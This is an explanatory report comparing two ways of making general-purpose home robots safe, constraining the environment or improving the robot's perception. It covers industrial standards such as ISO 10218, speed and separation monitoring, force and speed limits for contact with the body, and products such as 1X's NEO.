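# Making Home Robots Safe: Constraining the Environment or Improving the Robot

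## What are the two strategies, and why are homes the hard case?

General-purpose home robots have arms, and legs or wheels, and do ordinary chores such as emptying dishwashers, folding towels and carrying things from room to room. Robot vacuums have shared floors with people for more than twenty years, but they are low and light and do one job. A robot strong enough to lift a full laundry basket is also strong enough to knock somebody down or trap a hand in a drawer, and if it works in a kitchen, it will eventually hold something hot or sharp.

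Engineers have two ways to keep people safe around a robot. They can arrange its surroundings, and equip the people in them, so that a dangerous movement never reaches anyone. Or they can improve the robot itself until it perceives people and judges danger well enough to work among them. Factories have relied mainly on the first approach, and most experience with robots comes from factories. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) count around 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly machines that repeat a single task. Humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, are much rarer. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. The companies that want to put them in homes rely on the second approach.

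A home robot might have to carry a pan of hot oil from the stove to the sink while a toddler plays on the kitchen floor.

An engineer following the first strategy would try to keep the child and the moving pan apart. One way is to put a gate across the kitchen door, with a switch that holds the robot still whenever the gate is open. Another is to give the child a radio tag and have the robot halt when the tag comes within a couple of metres. The child is then an instrumented person, someone who wears or carries a device that reveals their position. The robot needs only a switch or a receiver and a rule for stopping, so it does not have to tell a toddler from a chair. The arrangement fails when an adult props the gate open or the tag is left on the edge of the bath.

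The second strategy leaves the kitchen as it is and requires the software to do much more. The cameras have to pick out a small child half hidden behind a chair. The software has to allow for the child suddenly grabbing the robot's leg, which adults rarely do. It also has to recognize that the pan is hot, which an ordinary camera image may not show, and that oil on skin is far worse than oil on tiles. Engineers call dangers like these semantic hazards because they depend on what things are, not only on where they are. The software then has to choose whether to wait, go round, or put the pan back on the stove. This strategy doesn't depend on a gate staying shut, but it fails when the software overlooks the child or misjudges the pan, and the parents have no easy way of telling beforehand that it will.

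### Four places to put safety

The two strategies are easier to tell apart if one asks whether safety depends on the space, the people, the robot's body, or its perception and judgement.

The environment strategy changes what surrounds the robot. It includes constraints on the space, such as gates, fences, marked zones and locked rooms, and measures that act on people, such as tags, vests, training and supervision. Both kinds need the household to cooperate. The agent strategy improves the robot's perception and judgement. The robot's body belongs to neither strategy but is useful to both, because a light, padded arm with weak motors hits softly whether or not there is a fence and whether or not the cameras detected anyone. Industry has a method based on this, called power and force limiting, which allows contact but caps its force. A safer body still doesn't remove every hazard, since padding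 won't stop hot oil in a kitchen from burning someone.

A real robot usually relies on several of the four at once. Stretch, a wheeled research robot with a telescoping arm, is a good example because its maker, Hello Robot, is frank about this. The *Robot Safety Guide* restricts the space by requiring flat floors and a distance of at least 3 metres from stairs or ledges. It also restricts the people. An experienced researcher must watch the robot at all times, ready to stop it, and anyone nearby who has not read the guide needs close supervision. Much of the remaining safety comes from the robot's body. It weighs 24 kg, most of it in the base, its main joints give way fairly easily, and its lowest-level software caps the force of the motors. Perception adds very little. Stretch has sensors that can detect a drop, but they do not stop the wheels, so it can drive itself down a flight of stairs.

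According to the same guide, the robot can become very dangerous when it holds a knife, a heavy object or breakable glass. This warning is relevant to every home robot with a soft body. Hello Robot sells Stretch for research in controlled indoor spaces and states that the robot lacks the certifications for consumer use at home.

### The order of risk reduction

Machine-safety engineers apply protective measures in a fixed order, which the international standard ISO 12100 sets for machinery in general. First, they design out the hazard, for example by using a weaker motor, rounding off an edge, or dropping a dangerous step from the job. Then they guard against any hazard that remains with a fence, an interlocked door, or a scanner that slows and stops the robot as somebody approaches (speed and separation monitoring). They rely on warnings and training only for the hazards that are left after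 that.

Removing a hazard comes first because the protection doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. Guards come next because they protect people only until they break or someone bypasses them. Warnings come last because a person has to read, remember and follow them every time, which a toddler won't do.

The order does not match the division between the two strategies. A fence and a line painted on the floor both belong to the environment strategy, but the fence is a guard and the line is only a warning. A camera system that spots a child and stops the arm is also a software guard, so the ranking does not by itself favour fences over perception. Comparing them also requires knowing how dependable each guard is, which engineers describe with three more terms.

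A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when the kitchen gate opens. A performance level is a grade, from a to e, for how reliably a safety function must work, with e the strictest. Engineers set the required grade based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. The pause button on Stretch's head has no such grade. It pauses the main joints, but Hello Robot warns that it is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and offers no safety guarantee for it.

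The third term, safe state, means a condition the robot can enter when something goes wrong and in which it harms nobody. An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually just stop moving, but finding a safe state for a humanoid is much harder. If a robot balancing on two legs loses power, it may fall on the child. If it freezes mid-stride with the pan tilted, the oil may keep pouring. A home robot may need several safe states and a way to choose among them, which means relying on judgement again when something has already gone wrong.

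### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A foundation-model robot uses a large model trained on broad data to perceive and act, whereas an older robot would run a program written for each task. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the towels in the basket", often with readings of the robot's joint positions, and outputs numbers that control the robot's movements for the next moment. It repeats this as new images arrive. To train the model, engineers collect recordings of chores, many made by people steering robots by remote control, and adjust the model until its output matches the recorded movements. They hope that, with enough variety in the recordings, the model will also produce sensible movements for towels and rooms that weren't recorded. Redwood, the model in 1X's home humanoid NEO, is a fairly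 small example. Segal (2025), in *1X*, gives its size as 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It runs on the robot's own computer and controls the arms, legs and torso jointly, while a separate language model, off the robot, turns spoken commands into structured input.

Some VLAs split the work between a slow part and a fast part. In *Helix*, from Figure, another American humanoid company, the slow part interprets the scene and the instruction and encodes the goal as a set of numbers, and the fast part turns those numbers into precise movements 200 times a second. If a towel slips, the fast part can correct the grip without waiting for the slow one. In the version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast part receives input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the position of the whole body, and it controls every joint from the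 legs to the fingers. Any caution the robot shows is spread through the numbers the model learned in training, so an inspector can't find and check a line reading "keep hot things away from children" unless engineers add a separate rule from outside.

### What a factory has and a home lacks

A factory could handle the hot pan simply by putting the robot behind a fence and telling staff to stay out. This works because of several features of factories that are easy to take for granted.

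The people who work around industrial robots are trained adults. They know roughly what the robot does, and a worker who climbs the fence can expect to be reprimanded. When 1X presented an earlier version of NEO, The Robot Report, a trade news site, also contrasted trained personnel in warehouses and factories with people at home. A home has toddlers, visitors, dogs, and sometimes people who are confused or unsteady on their feet. They have had no training, and several of them could not understand it.

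The tasks are fixed too. An arm that welds the same seam all day has a known reach and speed, so an engineer can work out where to put a fence. The engineer can't do that for a robot that folds laundry in the morning and cooks in the evening. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a VLA meant for unfamiliar homes, starts from the observation that every home is different, with different objects in different places. Each home also changes over time. In eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*, Figure contrasts structured commercial tasks with a living room, which "changes constantly".

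Risk assessment is also harder in homes. A specialist assesses each industrial robot installation by examining the machine in its location, listing what could go wrong there and choosing safety measures. A maker of home robots sells one design into thousands of kitchens that its engineers will never see, and an assessment of any one kitchen starts to go out of date when the family moves the table.

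In a workplace, an employer is responsible for the assessment. The employer has legal duties towards the staff, pays for the fence, has it repaired, answers for accidents, and controls who comes in. At home, the person who bought the robot has to handle safety and maintenance, usually with no training in either, and is also someone the robot could injure. Grandparents, plumbers and other people's children may come in too.

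Without these things, the environment strategy is much weaker, because someone has to install and maintain guards, and warnings only work if people can follow them. The strategy also conflicts with the robot's purpose. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a humanoid makes the beds and hands coffee to frail residents. A fence that kept the residents away from the robot would also prevent it from handing them coffee.

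Homes are hard for both strategies, partly for the same reasons. The variety that makes fences fail is also difficult for the model, because a new kitchen may differ from everything in its training data (distribution shift). Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

### Which robots are in homes in late 2026?

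Very few general-purpose ones, and those closest to the market come with a person in reserve.

The best-known is the NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall that weighs 66 pounds and has a soft outer body. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025 with a $200 deposit, at a price of $20,000 or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. It promised first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States, and in other countries from 2027 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company has since started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any ordinary buyer has one yet.

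It is also unclear how much of the work NEO does by itself. 1X's *NEO* order page offers early owners "basic autonomy". For chores the robot has not learned, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely. They can also steer it themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in October 2025, it did none of the tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2026) and sometimes fell over. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that the actions labelled as AI in the launch video were fully autonomous and that the company hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. The reporter's test is now more than a year old, a long time in this field. But in October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in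 the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset. OODA Loop also noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

The remote operator supplies perception and judgement, the fourth of the four places, but the judgement is a person's and arrives over a network. The operator is there only during booked sessions, so can't help if a child runs in while NEO is fetching something on its own.

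NEO also uses some of the environment strategy. The Robot Report mentions "no go" zones that the robot will not enter. 1X presents these as a privacy feature, but they would work just as well to keep the robot out of a nursery. Owners can also schedule chores for when they are out, as Jang and colleagues suggest, and an empty house is about the strongest environment constraint possible in a home.

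Other companies are further from putting robots in customers' homes. Figure plans to lease its robot to households for about $600 a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure CEO* (2026). Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*, an investor's newsletter, reports that Figure's roadmap has a small number of robots in real households in 2026, mainly to count how often a person has to step in, and larger pilots in 2027 and 2028. In September 2026 Figure published a test in 30 homes around San Francisco. The company had rented the homes, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports, and the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in rooms it had never been in. It completed a little over half of its attempts, and any attempt in which a person had to intervene for safety counted as a failure. Sunday, a start-up, plans a trial of its home robot for late 2026, according to Sacra's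 *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Tesla's Optimus humanoid should reach outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs rather than homes.

Industrial robot makers and the factories that buy from them favour the environment strategy. So do some humanoid companies that sell to those factories. Segal notes that Agility Robotics, for example, offers work cells alongside its warehouse humanoid, Digit. Figure and Physical Intelligence favour the agent strategy because they are trying to build models that work in homes nobody has prepared. 1X leans the same way but also relies on a soft body, a remote human and a few rooms the robot isn't allowed to enter.

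## How do factories keep robots and people apart?

Factories first used fences to keep people away from robots, and they still fence off most fast, heavy ones. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, was a programmable arm for moving parts of up to 500 pounds. General Motors installed it in a die-casting plant in the 1960s, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). An arm like that could not detect a person in its path, so people had to stay out of its reach. Since then, engineers have replaced parts of the fence with sensors, and in some workplaces sensors have replaced it entirely.

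### Fences, light curtains and scanners

A fence needs a gate so workers can clear jams and change tools. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops dangerous movement whenever the gate opens. In most cases the robot goes into a safe state as soon as a worker enters, according to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors.

Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new path, need a person inside with the power on. The worker then switches the robot to manual mode, which limits it to 250 mm per second, and holds a three-position switch half pressed. The robot stops if the worker lets go. It also stops if the worker squeezes hard, as people tend to do when frightened.

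Fences are awkward when a worker has to load a new part every minute. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, lets the worker reach in without opening a gate, and the robot stops when a hand breaks a beam. But the beams can't block a hand, so the curtain has to be far enough from the robot for the arm to stop before the hand reaches it. ISO 13855, the international standard on placing safeguards, has a formula for this distance, which Motion and Mechatronics gives as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the speed of the approaching body, and T is the time the robot takes to stop after a beam is broken. DDS is how far a hand can get past the beams before they detect it, and Z is an extra distance to allow for other errors. With K at 2 m/s, one of the values in the standard, and a robot that stops in 0.2 seconds, K × T is 0.4 metres.

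A light curtain also detects people only at the boundary. Once someone has stepped through it, the beams are clear again, even though the person is now beside the robot. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the arm struck the worker. The sensor seems to have worked correctly, since nothing was blocking the beam. To prevent such restarts, engineers add a restart interlock, which keeps the robot still until someone deliberately resets it.

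A laser scanner monitors an area by sweeping a beam across the floor and measuring the distance to whatever reflects it. It keeps detecting a person who stays inside the area, so the robot can restart by itself once the area is empty. Because the scanner measures distance, the robot can also slow down when somebody is a few metres away and stop only if they come closer. The fence may then be unnecessary, and people and robots can share the same floor.

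### Sharing the workspace

Engineers have three main methods for letting people into a robot's space while it runs automatically. In hand-guided control, the robot moves only while a worker steers it and holds down a switch. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it always halts before a detected person can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits only gentle contact. OSHA notes that companies often combine SSM with PFL, so that the robot works fast when nobody is near and, when someone approaches, slows to a speed at which a collision would be tolerable.

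SSM's practical advantage is that it works with ordinary, strong industrial arms. Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, which applied SSM to such arms, says in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that SSM puts fewer limits on tools, speed and loads than the other methods. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) expect SSM or plain separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications, because a fast arm has trouble staying within the contact limits.

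### ISO 10218:2025 and the end of the "cobot"

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition in February 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot by itself, which the standard classes as partly completed machinery. Part 2 is for integrators, the people who turn an arm into a working installation. It covers the "robot application", meaning the arm, its gripper, its program, the objects it handles and the machinery around it. An application with its safeguards is a "robot cell".

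*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) lists scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence around the cell. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group behind the revision, also points out that Part 2 applies to whoever does the integrating. A factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself takes on the integrator's duties, even if nobody there thinks of the work as integration.

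Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving arm that weighs at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg object) and a top speed of 250 mm per second, or one metre in four seconds. All other robots are Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that the safety functions of a Class I robot need only performance level b, while those of a Class II robot need level d, which the 2011 edition required for all robots. The lower requirement makes Class I robots cheaper to build, but very few useful arms are likely to qualify.

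Part 2 also sets default levels for individual safety functions in an application. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is level d for a protective stop, which a scanner or gate switch triggers, and only level c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. The protective stop needs to be more reliable because people trust it to work when they walk up to the robot, whereas the emergency stop is a backup for when something has already failed. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment and document it.

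The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on sharing space with robots. Integrators previously had to combine that document, which had a weaker status, with the main standard. The SSM formulas are now in a binding annex of Part 2. The tables of contact limits moved to another annex and are still not binding, although the main text refers to them.

The most visible change is in vocabulary. For years, companies sold light arms with force sensors as collaborative robots, or "cobots". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An arm that is harmless when it handles boxes of tissues can be dangerous when it handles hot metal bolts. OSHA similarly notes that robots that can lift only 3 kg look harmless but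 can have very dangerous uses. Hello Robot's warning about giving its light research robot a knife follows the same logic.

Buying an arm with certified safety functions is therefore not enough to make it safe to work beside. An outside laboratory can certify that the arm's speed limit or protective stop works to the required level, but somebody still has to examine the gripper, the load, the movements and the place where people will stand. In a home, the object in the gripper changes from minute to minute, so it isn't obvious what would count as the "application".

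IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts of the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A company that follows them can therefore presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. The United States adopted the text as R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*).

None of this covers a home robot. Part 2 excludes consumer products for household use and any place where the public or "non-working adults" have access. It also excludes the hazards of moving around on a mobile platform, so even in a factory it would cover only part of the risk from a wheeled robot. ANSI notes that engineers can still use the principles of ISO 10218 for other robots. SSM is the principle most worth examining, because it lets people walk freely near a strong machine.

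### How speed and separation monitoring sets the distance

The idea behind SSM is that a robot needs time to stop and a person keeps walking in the meantime. If the gap between them is always larger than the distance the two can close before the robot is still, a moving robot never touches anyone. With constant speeds, the minimum gap is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the person crossing the limit to the robot starting to brake, and $T_s$ is the braking time. $S_s$ is the distance the robot travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching past the point where the sensor detects the body, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey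 of sensors, uses matching terms and gives $v_h$ as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, when nothing measures the person's speed.

In this example, an arm moves at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.15 metres. $C$ is 0.2 metres and $Z$ is 0.1 metres. The table shows how the distance adds up, and how much of it would remain if the sensors had no delay, no gap in coverage and no measurement error.

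| Term | What it covers | In the example | With perfect sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | The person's walk until the arm is still | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| $v_r T_r$ | The arm's travel before it brakes | 0.20 m | 0 |
| $S_s$ | The arm's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | Reaching past the sensor | 0.20 m | 0 |
| $Z$ | Measurement error | 0.10 m | 0 |
| Total | | 1.45 m | 0.63 m |

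Better sensing can therefore remove at most a little over half of the distance in this example. The real figure is lower, because some of the reaction time comes from the robot's controller, not its sensors. The remaining 0.63 metres comes from the stopping time and stopping distance, which depend on the arm's weight, speed and brakes, so better cameras and software can't reduce it. For this reason, *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), an engineering blog post, argues that SSM would work better if manufacturers improved how their robots stop and published fuller data on it.

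A sensor that measures the person's speed can reduce the required gap further. In the example, the gap falls from 1.45 to 1.05 metres if the person is walking at 0.8 m/s. But the person can speed up while the robot is braking, so a system that relies on the measured speed also has to allow for acceleration. Even the standard figure of 1.6 m/s is too low for somebody who is running.

Slowing the robot down is often simpler. If the arm in the example moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance, and the required gap drops to about 1 metre. This is why many installations use zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement: the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when they are in a yellow one, and stops when they enter the red one. These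 systems typically don't measure the person's speed. A more flexible system solves the same formula for speed, using the current distance to calculate how fast the robot may move towards the person. The robot then slows gradually instead of in steps.

Newer arms can have much shorter separation distances. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e, an arm that Universal Robots sells for shared workspaces, before adding $C$ and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds.

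The real gap would be larger, because the 4 milliseconds cover only the robot's controller. If a sensor took another 0.1 seconds to detect the person, the person's walking alone would add 0.16 metres. The settings also look too favourable, because stopping from 5 m/s within 5 cm would require braking at about 25 times the acceleration of gravity. An arm that brakes steadily and stops in 5 cm and 100 milliseconds starts from about 1 m/s.

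### What the method assumes

SSM protects people only if the assumptions behind its numbers hold. The sensors and the stopping function have to be safety-rated, meaning engineers have designed and tested them to a required performance level, so that a fault stops the robot rather than leaving a person undetected. An ordinary webcam doesn't qualify, even if it rarely misses anyone.

The system also has to account for areas its sensors can't see, such as the space behind a pallet, where a worker could be standing. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* therefore measures the protective distance to any space a person could occupy, not only to people the sensors have detected. If a hidden corner is close to the robot, the robot has to slow down or stop as if someone were there. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford,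 Szabo and colleagues (2012) at the US standards agency NIST tracked people with several laser scanners and then added monitoring for blocked views.

An integrator can place scanners so that pillars and machines leave no dangerous gaps in their coverage, but a new stack of pallets can create one, so the layout has to stay the same. OSHA calls for a separate risk assessment for each application, even when two in the same plant use identical equipment, because one robot may stand next to a wall, where its arm could trap somebody, and the other beside a walkway.

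Integrators and employers share the work of checking. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal, that an integrator must now consider in the risk assessment, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. For SSM, the instruction handbook has to give the stopping distances and the number of people the application allows for. OSHA says that a visual inspection is not enough, and that employers should keep checking the stopping performance and safety settings after the robot goes into service.

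Test procedures are equally specific. *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol from the European robot-safety project COVR, uses a high-speed camera to check whether a robot arm keeps its distance. It applies only to indoor factories and warehouses and validates protection against one hazardous situation at a time. The user must complete the risk assessment first.

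Finally, as Vu explains, SSM treats a moving robot as dangerous and a stationary one as safe. This is not always true of a humanoid or of a robot carrying a dangerous load. Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acid, so an integrator has to deal with those separately.

### Detecting something without recognizing it

Factories that use SSM rely on sensors, as home robots do, but SSM needs only very simple perception. A scanner has to detect that something is within a certain distance. It doesn't have to distinguish a worker from a forklift or an empty box, because the robot can stop for all of them.

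This makes the sensor much easier to test. An engineer can place a dark test object at the edge of the zone, where it is hardest to detect, and check that the robot stops. The engineer doesn't have to try every kind of clothing or posture, as they would with software that had learned to recognize people from pictures. The drawback is that the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily. A box left in the red zone halts production until somebody moves it, which a factory can prevent by keeping the floor clear.

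The engineers still have to judge what things are, but they do so beforehand. Using 1.6 m/s means assuming that whatever is approaching moves like a walking adult. The 1.45 metres in the example would be the same whether the gripper held tissues or a knife, so the integrator has to decide in advance which objects the robot may handle and what other precautions each one requires. This is manageable when the robot handles the same few parts all day.

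## How much safety can be built into the robot's body?

Speed and separation monitoring works only if a sensor detects the person in time. With power and force limiting (PFL), engineers choose the robot's weight, shape, speed and maximum force so that if it does touch somebody, the contact hurts little or not at all. PFL is attractive for homes because the family doesn't have to do anything.

### Limits for each part of the body

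The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now part of ISO 10218. They cover two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp part of the body against another surface, as when it closes a drawer on somebody's hand. In transient contact, the body part can move away, as when a passing arm bumps a shoulder. People tolerate more force for a moment than continuously, so the limits for an impact of less than half a second are generally twice the clamping limits.

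DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists both sets of limits. The table gives some of them, along with the stiffness of each body part (the force needed to press it in by one millimetre). The last column, calculated from the others, gives the energy the body part has absorbed when a brief impact reaches its limit. One joule is about the energy of a 100 g apple that has fallen one metre.

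| Part of the body | Clamping limit | Brief-impact limit | Stiffness | Energy at the brief-impact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.03 J |
| Forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 0.06 J |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.5 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 1.6 J |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 2.4 J |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 1.9 J |

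A robot must also meet limits on pressure, which range from 110 N/cm² on the face to 300 N/cm² on a fingertip. Pressure limits matter most for corners and edges, while force limits matter most for large or padded parts, which can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over without pressing hard on any one spot.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. DGUV explains that the limits are the third quartile of the results, so about three in four participants had already begun to feel pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of very slight injuries, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes as swelling or a minor bruise.

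The force limits have weaker support than their precision suggests. Behrens and Zimmermann point out that nobody had verified the values from the review, including the stiffness figures, in experiments on people (*Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, 2021). The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has since struck and pinched more than 100 volunteers under controlled conditions to produce replacement values. ISO nevertheless kept the old limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (*Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

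### From a force limit to a speed limit

Because a robot can control its speed before a collision but not the force once the collision has begun, engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model of two masses with a spring between them. One mass, $m_R$, is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that contributes to the impact. The other, $m_H$, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the flesh.

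Suppose the robot arrives at speed $v$ and the person is standing still. The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. At that moment the two together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ is the combined effective mass:

$$\frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

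All of that energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so setting the two energies equal at the maximum permitted force gives

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The specification's rule of thumb estimates an arm's effective mass by adding half the mass of its moving parts to the mass of its load. An arm with 12 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper therefore has an effective mass of 6 kg.

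A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so $\mu$ is 0.55 kg. With a force limit of 280 N and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the arm may hit the hand at up to 1.4 m/s. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. Here $\mu$ is 5.2 kg and the highest permitted speed is about 0.8 m/s. The permitted speed is higher for the hand, even though the hand is three times as stiff, because a light hand gets pushed out of the way.

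That advantage disappears if the hand is against a worktop. The hand can't recoil, so $\mu$ becomes the full 6 kg, the clamping limit of 140 N applies, and the permitted speed falls to 0.2 m/s. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) applies the same reasoning to two common industrial arms, which are heavier, and gets 0.13 and 0.16 m/s.

Zanella and colleagues criticize the specification for lowering the force limit for clamping but keeping the ordinary effective mass of the body part, as if a trapped hand could still move away. In the example, that would permit 0.7 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The model also assumes that the motors don't push after contact. If they do, the force keeps rising, so the robot must also detect the collision and stop.

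PFL can work without good perception, but only if the robot moves slowly. If the robot can't identify which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the worst case, which is the face. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. They estimate that the same arm could move more than ten times faster if it could reliably identify the body part and rule out clamping.

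A factory would rarely accept such slow movement, but a home might. At 0.1 m/s, a 60 cm reach takes six seconds. Emptying a dishwasher of 50 items, at two such reaches per item, would take ten minutes of arm movement plus the trips to the cupboards. Many owners would put up with that, particularly if they were out.

### Heads, knives and hot pans

The limits are much stricter for the head than for the rest of the body. They do not double for brief impacts, as they do elsewhere, and bone gives so little that the force reaches its limit after the head has absorbed very little energy. The chest can absorb more than fifty times as much energy as the face. A blow to the head can also damage the eyes or the brain, and a pain threshold measured on a jaw muscle is a poor predictor of either injury.

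DGUV tells integrators to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. An integrator can often meet these requirements by keeping the arm low, since the workers are standing adults. In a home, a toddler's head is at about the height of a kitchen drawer, so the arm has no comparably safe working height.

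The calculation doesn't apply to sharp objects, because all of the limits assume blunt contact. The edge of a knife might touch only a square millimetre of skin. At the clamping limit for the back of the hand, about 190 N/cm², that area allows a force of only 2 N, the weight of a large apple. This figure is only illustrative, since the volunteers in Mainz reported pain from a blunt probe.

Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, measured how much impact energy it takes for an edge to cut. They hung pig feet, in place of human hands, from one pendulum and swung a second pendulum into them at an angle 1,080 times, with different pieces of metal on the front. With an unfinished right-angled edge, they saw no cuts or grazes below 0.78 J. At 1.4 m/s, the speed the formula permits for a blunt blow to a free hand, the 6 kg arm has a kinetic energy of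 5.8 J, more than seven times as much. A kitchen knife is also far sharper than the metal edge, and head-on blows cut at less than half the energy of glancing ones. Some cuts occurred at the lowest settings tested, so the true threshold may be lower still.

Stopping on contact helps prevent injuries. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann et al., 2026) describes how the German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight arm with knives, screwdrivers and needles on animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into the tissue. With force and speed limiting switched on, the researchers saw no injuries. They still concluded that robots working near people should not have sharp-edged tools.

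A hot pan can burn a hand even in slow, gentle contact, but the formula doesn't include temperature. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) therefore call for separate criteria for heat, sharp objects and clamping in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*.

### Light, soft and easy to push

Makers of home robots can change three variables in the formula: the robot's effective mass, the contact stiffness and the contact area.

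Reducing a robot's mass is the most direct way to make its body safer. Most humanoids are heavy. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives their average weight as 66 kg and their average height as 163 cm. 1X's NEO weighs 30 kg, less than half the average weight. Even so, if its whole weight took part in a collision with an adult's chest, the safe speed limit would be about 0.4 m/s, roughly a third of normal walking speed.

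The weight near the hand of a moving arm matters more than the total. A conventional robot arm has a motor and gearbox at each joint, so the shoulder has to swing the elbow and wrist motors. With tendon drives, which NEO uses, the motors can be closer to the torso and pull on the joints through cords, much as muscles in the forearm move the fingers. This makes the arm lighter where it is most likely to hit somebody.

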